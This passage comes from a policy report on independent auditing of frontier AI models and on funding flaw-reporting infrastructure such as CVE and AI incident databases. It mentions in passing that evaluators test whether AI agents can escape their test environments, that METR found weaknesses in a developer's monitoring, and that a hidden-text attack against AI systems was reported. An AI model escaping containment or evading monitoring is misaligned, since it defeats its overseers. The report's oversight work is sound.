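| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Starts a pilot with up to five verification organizations |
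| Virginia HB 797 | Law | Lets a state commission study whether the idea would work |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill | Would create a voluntary license |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Would have licensed organizations assess frontier models for catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Would require an assessment of large frontier developers every six months by an organization licensed through the Commerce Department |

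Illinois's measure is the only one already passed that clearly requires developers to give an outsider access. California's SB 813 sets rules for organizations that want official recognition, but developers don't have to use a recognized organization.

The Illinois audit has two limits. Developers must "annually retain a third party", so they choose and hire their own auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, whose requirements include publishing a safety framework. A developer could therefore pass with a weak framework that met the law's minimum requirements.

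These measures also concentrate on catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues want verification to cover everyday uses too, in proportion to the possible harm. A model might need an outside check when it screens job applicants, even if it needs none for drafting emails. A company that sold Alder as a guide to children's medicines could then need an independent test even if Alder posed no catastrophic risk.

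### Frontier AI auditing and its assurance levels

AEF-1 gives readers a way to judge whether a test was independent, but a fully independent test can still be shallow. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal that also called for legal protection for auditors, adds a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Its auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The four AI Assurance Levels work as follows:

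- AAL-1 is the best current practice at the time of the proposal. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends this as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. The audit also looks at risks across the company. The proposal sets this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
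- AAL-3 would take still less for granted. It is not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

By this scale, METR's work inside Anthropic was probably a step toward AAL-2, because METR tested a live internal system instead of relying on a description of it. The short visit to OpenAI is harder to place, because the evaluators worked on site but lacked direct access to important data.

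The proposal also has stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest than AEF-1. It would address recent employment by requiring waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favorable auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal also calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, such as the clearinghouse outlined in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026).

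Many of the proposal's authors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. That gives them practical knowledge, but also an interest in creating demand for audits. This conflict of interest is a good reason for the accrediting body to include people who do not sell or perform audits.

### Does testing mainly lend companies credibility?

A developer can gain from an outside test even if it changes nothing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Kalkar and colleagues worry that if developers set the terms of testing, it will come to serve their purposes.

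Suppose 30% of new models have a serious hidden problem. If a tester with good access would find and report 80% of such problems, and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers the chance that a model has one from 30% to about 8%. If a short deadline and missing documents mean the tester would report only 30% of them, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 23%, though the developer could announce it in the same way.

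The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sees more value in third-party assessments. Its report says that, "where appropriate", they can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply expertise that a company lacks. But if developers alone decide where testing is appropriate, they can leave out the areas where they expect bad results.

METR's work is better evidence that testers given access can stay independent. During a visit in March, METR found real weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A tester that existed only to lend credibility would have had no reason to publish that disagreement. Still,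 Anthropic volunteered in both cases, so they are weak evidence of how a developer with more to hide would treat its evaluators.

Refusing to test on developers' terms would not produce better evidence either. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that publishing more information cannot replace outside checks, because some details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. The September letter describes embedded evaluators as a complement to public transparency and wider access for other researchers. That is reasonable as long as the other kinds of access grow too. If developers admitted a few chosen evaluators but kept suspending other researchers' accounts, the critics would have a much stronger case.

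Reports would also be harder to misuse if they clearly stated the limits of what they cover. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every finding apply only to the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined, and that the report list what the evaluator left out. An embedded team might spend months checking whether Alder's agents can escape their test environment and never ask Alder how much painkiller to give a child. Alder's developer could still advertise the test, but the pharmacist could use the list to show parents that the test had not covered medical advice.

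## What keeps shared reporting and testing infrastructure running?

The pharmacist's report depends on a website, on editors who read submissions and on engineers who keep the testing software working. Someone has to pay for these every year. Most of the AI projects are too young to have lost a major funder, but the CVE program, which has numbered software vulnerabilities since 1999, nearly lost its only major funder in April 2025.

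### How CVE nearly stopped

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sponsors the CVE Program. The nonprofit MITRE runs it and, according to the program's contact page, owns the trademark. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reported that the program had 470 contributors in September 2025 and that about 90% of the material came from voluntary contributions.

In mid-April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run a vulnerability database was about to expire. The website would stay up, but MITRE would add no new entries after April 16, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The program expected more than 45,000 entries that year, so each day's delay would have left, on average, more than 120 flaws without a shared identification number.

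CISA found money at the last minute and extended MITRE's contract for the CVE program by 11 months. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* gives the contract's value as $57.8 million, but the contract also covered related work, such as a list of common types of software weakness. Nobody outside the program seems to know what CVE alone costs. Sources in CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program* gave conflicting figures for CISA's annual spending on it, one about $25 million and the other $60 million.

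Even $60 million is a small sum for the US government, so cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Much of the world relied on CVE, but CVE Board member Pete Allor says in CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) that the program used to compete with other projects for whatever was left in CISA's budget.

### Safer funding on secret terms

The immediate danger to CVE's funding has passed. The CVE Board's January 2026 minutes record that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that plans extended well beyond that date. Sources told CSO that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that CVE now appeared to have a protected line in CISA's budget.

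The contract's terms remain secret, even from the Board. One member has repeatedly asked to see it, and MITRE has refused, citing legal protections. A source described it to CSO as "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Outsiders therefore can't check how long the money will last or how much notice CISA would have to give before cancelling. US agencies can usually cancel a contract for their own convenience, so a long contract offers less security than it seems to.

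The Board's 24 members mainly advise, while MITRE makes the final decisions. The organizations that supply most of the data have little formal say in how the program works.

In September 2025, CISA argued that it should keep leading CVE because it answers to the American people, whereas private entities would put "shareholder value over national security". That is a fair objection to handing CVE to a company, but a charity has no shareholders. Board members replied that the US government is one contributor among 470. Taxpayers had paid for only 2,264 of the nearly 23,500 entries added in the previous six months, or 9.6%. That count understates the government's role, because the other contributors depend on the website, software and rules that the contract pays for.

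Some lawmakers tried to write the CVE program into law through the annual defense bill. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, traces the plan to the 2025 contract crisis. According to the security company runZero, the amendment would have made CISA the program's operating authority and set up a formal board to govern it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, reported in August that the House Rules Committee had not selected the amendment and that CISA officials had warned that rigid rules could make the program harder to adapt. A statute would make it harder for an agency to drop CVE quietly, but Congress would still have to fund it, and other countries would depend even more on American politics.

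In 2025, CISA said it was evaluating ways to bring in other funders. Its September 2026 white paper concentrates on governance, participation, data systems and the quality of entries, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that CISA could already measure many of the signs of success the paper suggests but doesn't publish the results. Without those results, contributors cannot tell whether the secret contract is improving the service.

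Budgeting is also difficult when the workload changes so quickly. Just Security cited industry forecasts of 50,000 new entries in 2026, which did not account for new AI models that find flaws on their own. By autumn, the forecast was 96,000, according to O'Flaherty (2026) in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, and VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 by mid-November. A budget based on the first forecast would have provided about half the intended money per entry.

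### A backlog and four alternatives

A service can also fail gradually while its website stays up. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, takes CVE entries and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. Its funding ran short in early 2024, and NIST stopped adding important details to many entries. Security software then had to get the information elsewhere or leave those flaws unranked.

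NIST never fully caught up. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyze every entry. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit and software that the US federal government uses or classes as critical. This is a sensible way to ration a small staff, but a hospital in Kenya may depend on software outside these priorities.

The two crises drew attention to four alternatives:

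- The CVE Foundation is a US nonprofit that CVE Board members set up to take over the program. Allor, its treasurer, wants governments to contribute money without getting a veto, and gave its planned budget as "low eight-figure", which means at least $10 million. In autumn 2025, Allor expected backers to come forward within weeks. By March 2026, the foundation was reconsidering its plans because CISA's funding had improved.
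- The European Union Vulnerability Database is a public service of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It organizes flaws by their CVE numbers, as CyberScoop explains, and adds advice from vendors and national response teams.
- GCVE, from Luxembourg's computer incident response center, has no central office that hands out numbers. Each participating organization issues its own, with a prefix that identifies the issuer. Existing CVE numbers remain valid under a reserved prefix.
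- The Global Vulnerability Catalog is a proposal from a US think tank. Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* would build it on CVE, with money and operational help from several governments. Industry and charities would also contribute.

More catalogs provide more backups, but they could also break the shared numbering that makes CVE useful. A hospital's scanner might list a flaw under a European number while the vendor announces the fix under an American one. If nobody has matched the two numbers, the hospital may not realize that a fix exists. With 100,000 new flaws a year, a 3% matching error rate would affect 3,000 of them. Nicholas Leiserson, a lead author of the Global Vulnerability Catalog proposal, told CyberScoop that such a catalog loses almost all its usefulness once it fragments, and that governments are the most likely cause of fragmentation.

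So far, the European database and GCVE have limited this risk by keeping the CVE numbers. The risk would grow if the EU changed its Cyber Resilience Act to refer to ENISA's own identifiers, which CSO says people have begun to discuss. AI flaws, by contrast, have no widely used common number.

### What changed after Heartbleed

Free software can also run out of money without anyone noticing. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from servers' memory. The flaw had been in the code for two years. The project was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Its other income came mainly from consulting, which left developers less time for maintenance.

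Within weeks, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and a dozen technology companies that had used OpenSSL for free each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.6 million in total. Part of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

The fund helped OpenSSL, but it could not identify every neglected project in advance. In December 2021, attackers began exploiting a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool maintained by volunteers. By then, the Open Source Security Foundation, another Linux Foundation project, had replaced the fund. In 2022, the foundation published a security plan that would cost about $150 million over two years, and companies initially pledged $30 million. In March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million to the foundation and a related project to help maintainers handle the surge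 in AI-generated reports.

Some companies are spending far more on their own projects. IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell, which looks for and fixes flaws in open-source packages, is backed by $5 billion. But a Red Hat engineer told Poireault that its mission is to serve the company's own enterprise customers, so a small project that none of those customers uses may see little benefit.

Germany uses public money to maintain open-source software. Its Sovereign Tech Fund started in 2022 and is now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency. By late 2024, it had invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects, including €1 million in GNOME, a desktop system for Linux. The agency contracts for specific work, such as security improvements and better documentation, and each project keeps control of its code. But the money depends on the German budget, and a contract for new features doesn't pay anyone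 to answer security reports after it ends.

### Who maintains the AI tools?

AI reporting and testing projects have better licensing than funding. This table shows what would remain of each project if its current organization stopped maintaining it.

| Project | Who maintains it | Who pays | What others could keep | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | The researchers who built it and their partners | No publicly announced long-term funder | The code and the report format | The website and its connections to recipients |
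| AI Incident Database | The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | Grants, donations and help from partner organizations | The code and downloadable copies of the data | Editors who check and label incidents |
| AVID | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit | Largely volunteer work | The code and published reports | People who review submissions |
| Inspect | The UK AI Security Institute, with Meridian Labs | Mainly British taxpayers | The code, for any purpose | Paid engineers and support |
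| Promptfoo | OpenAI | OpenAI | Released versions, for any purpose | A maintainer that does not compete with other developers |

The AI Incident Database has survived one change of host. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, launched it in 2020, and the Responsible AI Collaborative later took it over. Open code and data probably made the move easier, but the database also needs people to review new submissions, and people who knew it moved to the new host.

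Inspect has a richer backer in the British government, which put £100 million into the institute's predecessor in 2023, though this had to cover all its work. If a future government withdrew its support, METR, Apollo Research and others could keep using Inspect and share the cost of maintaining it. Meridian Labs would be the natural choice to lead that work, but the nonprofit also maintains Petri, so trouble there would affect two of the best-known testing tools.

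Shared testing tools can change owners. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo, a tool that companies use to test AI applications, including by automated red teaming. Promptfoo remains open source under the MIT license, so OpenAI cannot withdraw versions that people have already downloaded, but it can decide which features to build next and whether to put them in the free version.

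A tester who uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's now has to explain why the result is fair, even though there is no evidence that OpenAI has altered the tool to favor its own models. Testers can reduce this problem by recording which version they used and repeating important tests with another tool. Anthropic, by contrast, gave its testing tool Petri to an outside organization, Meridian Labs.

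A less obvious weakness of FLARE-AI is that its most useful connection is to CERT/CC, whose coordination work CISA sponsors along with the CVE program. If CISA lost much of its budget, the security researcher could lose both the coordinator for the hidden-text attack and the program that assigns it a CVE number, so neither organization is much of a backup for the other.

### The clearinghouse and the pooled fund

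The two most detailed funding proposals for AI cover third-party testing, not flaw reporting. Both would stop developers from choosing and paying their own testers.

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a US federal clearinghouse that would set minimum standards for AI auditors, accredit them and assign them to audits. Fees from AI companies that opted in would fund the auditors.

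Garcia and Siegel Singh propose that private auditors do the technical work under government oversight because, they say, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. This keeps the testing outside the government, but political pressure could still affect the office that accredits and assigns the auditors. Another weakness of an opt-in system is that the company that most needs an audit can stay out.

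Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, prefer a fund run by an independent nonprofit. Leading developers would each contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate them so that none worked with the same developer for too long.

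Koivula and Tlaie cite as a precedent the German association that grew into the TÜV testing organizations. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded it to inspect and insure boilers after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. Boiler owners had a strong reason to join because an explosion would destroy their own property, but an AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model causes. Koivula and Tlaie accept that liability law would have to strengthen developers' incentive to join, and that insurers would find global AI risks harder to price than local ones.

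Pooled funding protects assessors better against pressure from one developer than against pressure from the whole industry. If five companies each contributed $20 million, one company's departure would cost the fund a fifth of its income. But all five might object to the same strict test and threaten to leave together. Charitable or public money would make that threat less serious.

Neither proposal would automatically help the pharmacist. Auditors could spend the whole $100 million testing for weapons and cyberattack risks while AVID's volunteers struggled to review a report about painkillers. If the fund set aside 5% for them, reporting systems would get $5 million a year. That is less than the CVE Foundation's planned budget, but it could pay for many editors and engineers.

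### Five kinds of host compared

A nonprofit foundation, an existing public agency or a body created by treaty could also run AI reporting and testing systems. "Ease of exit" in the table means how easily users could switch operators if theirs failed or lost their trust.

| Host | Money | Neutrality | Legal authority | Reach beyond rich countries | Ease of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | Opt-in fees from AI companies | Separates auditors from developers, but not from US politics | Could accredit auditors; audits stay voluntary unless Congress requires them | Low, since it would serve US policy | Hard, if only one body can accredit |
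| Pooled industry fund | Perhaps $10–50 million a year per large developer | Good toward one company, weaker toward the industry | Only what contracts provide | Low, unless its rules reserve money for this | Moderate, since assessors could find other funders |
| Nonprofit foundation | Membership fees, grants and donations | Depends on its donors and board | None | Potentially good, if voting doesn't depend on fees | Easy, if code and data are open |
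| Public agency | Taxes | Good toward companies, weaker toward its own government | Can be strong, including a duty to report | Others can use its data but rarely control it | Easy for public data, hard for legal duties |
| Treaty body | Dues from governments | No single owner, but governments bargain over decisions | Strong only where members pass laws | Best, if poorer members have votes and paid staff | Hard, because governments must agree |

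No single type of institution does everything well. A foundation suits shared software, because testers in Kenya and Canada can use the same code without their countries agreeing on a law. But only a public authority can compel a developer to report a death. A treaty body could give more countries a say, but negotiating the treaty could take years, and people would need somewhere to send reports in the meantime.

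The US government is already trying a clearinghouse for ordinary software flaws called Gold Eagle, which it launched in July 2026 to coordinate reports and repairs. CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department are involved. Experts think the government's promises are overblown, but that the program could help organizations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

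### If the main funder leaves in 30 days

Suppose that on March 1 the largest funder of each kind of host announces that it will stop paying on March 31.

The federal clearinghouse might lose its biggest fee-paying developer. The accreditation office could then continue with fewer staff, but it would probably have to cancel audits. The departing company would also escape its own audit. Congress could prevent this by making the fee and the audit compulsory.

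The pooled fund would face the same problem if it were voluntary. If companies paid each year's contribution in January, the fund could finish the assessments it had already started. A contract requiring a year's notice before leaving would give the fund time to find another member. The contract would not give assessors continued access to the departing company's models unless it covered that too.

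A foundation's fate would depend on its savings and on how evenly it had spread its funding. Take a database that costs $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month, and has a reserve of $600,000:

| Who was paying | Monthly gap after the largest funder leaves | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One funder paid everything | $100,000 | 6 months |
| One paid 60%, four paid 10% each | $60,000 | 10 months |
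| Four paid 25% each | $25,000 | 24 months |

Having five funders is therefore less safe than having four if one of the five provides most of the money. The calculation also covers only the loss of one funder. If all four are AI companies, several could leave at once when the industry's profits fall.

For a public agency, this test is close to what happened to CVE. Agencies usually cannot build large reserves because they have to spend their money within a set period. But a government can find emergency money quickly if it wants to, as CISA did for CVE. The National Vulnerability Database fared worse. Two years after its funding ran short, NIST was still leaving out part of the work.

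A treaty can require longer notice before a government withdraws, but it can't force that government to keep paying. In January 2025, the United States announced it would leave the World Health Organization, where it was the largest funder. The withdrawal took a year to become final, but the US stopped paying well before then. The organization survived because it had many other members, but it cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. An AI body funded by dues from 50 governments would probably survive a similar loss, though it might have to lay off the staff who help poorer members.

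### Which safeguards do the precedents support?

The evidence is strongest for open formats and public copies of the data. When CVE was in trouble, other organizations could build on its numbers, and Ben Edwards of the security company Bitsight told CyberScoop that much of the software behind it was also available. An AI flaw database could publish its records weekly and have another organization keep a copy in a different country. Once a year, that organization could try to restart the service from the copy, which would reveal any missing passwords or undocumented steps.

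A successor to CVE might have a copy of all the data and still need permission to use the name, because MITRE owns the trademark. The host of an AI flaw database could agree in advance to transfer the name, web address and numbering system if it stopped providing the service. The agreement should define "stopped", for example as 14 days without processing new reports, so that the successor doesn't have to argue about it after the service fails.

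A coordinator that holds private reports, such as details of the hidden-text attack, cannot back them up by posting them online. It could leave an encrypted copy with a second coordinator, which would receive the key only if the first one closed. This adds some risk of a leak, but without the copy, a sudden closure could leave dozens of developers unaware of flaws that researchers had already reported.

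There is a good case for having several funders, but their support has not always been steady. The companies that paid after Heartbleed gave OpenSSL more financial security than $2,000 in donations could, but interest faded between disasters, and Log4j still depended on volunteers. A grant to build a new reporting website does little for the person running it three years later, so the most helpful funding is regular money for routine work, such as answering email and updating software.

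Keeping funding separate from control has also worked well. The US aviation regulator funds a confidential reporting system that NASA runs, and Germany's agency funds software without taking it over. AI companies could fund a flaw database on similar terms, with public contracts, a cap on each donor's share and no power for donors to remove reports. Some companies would refuse to pay without a vote in how the database is run. Giving them one would bring in money to help keep the database open, but the pharmacist would have less reason to trust it with a report about one of their chatbots.
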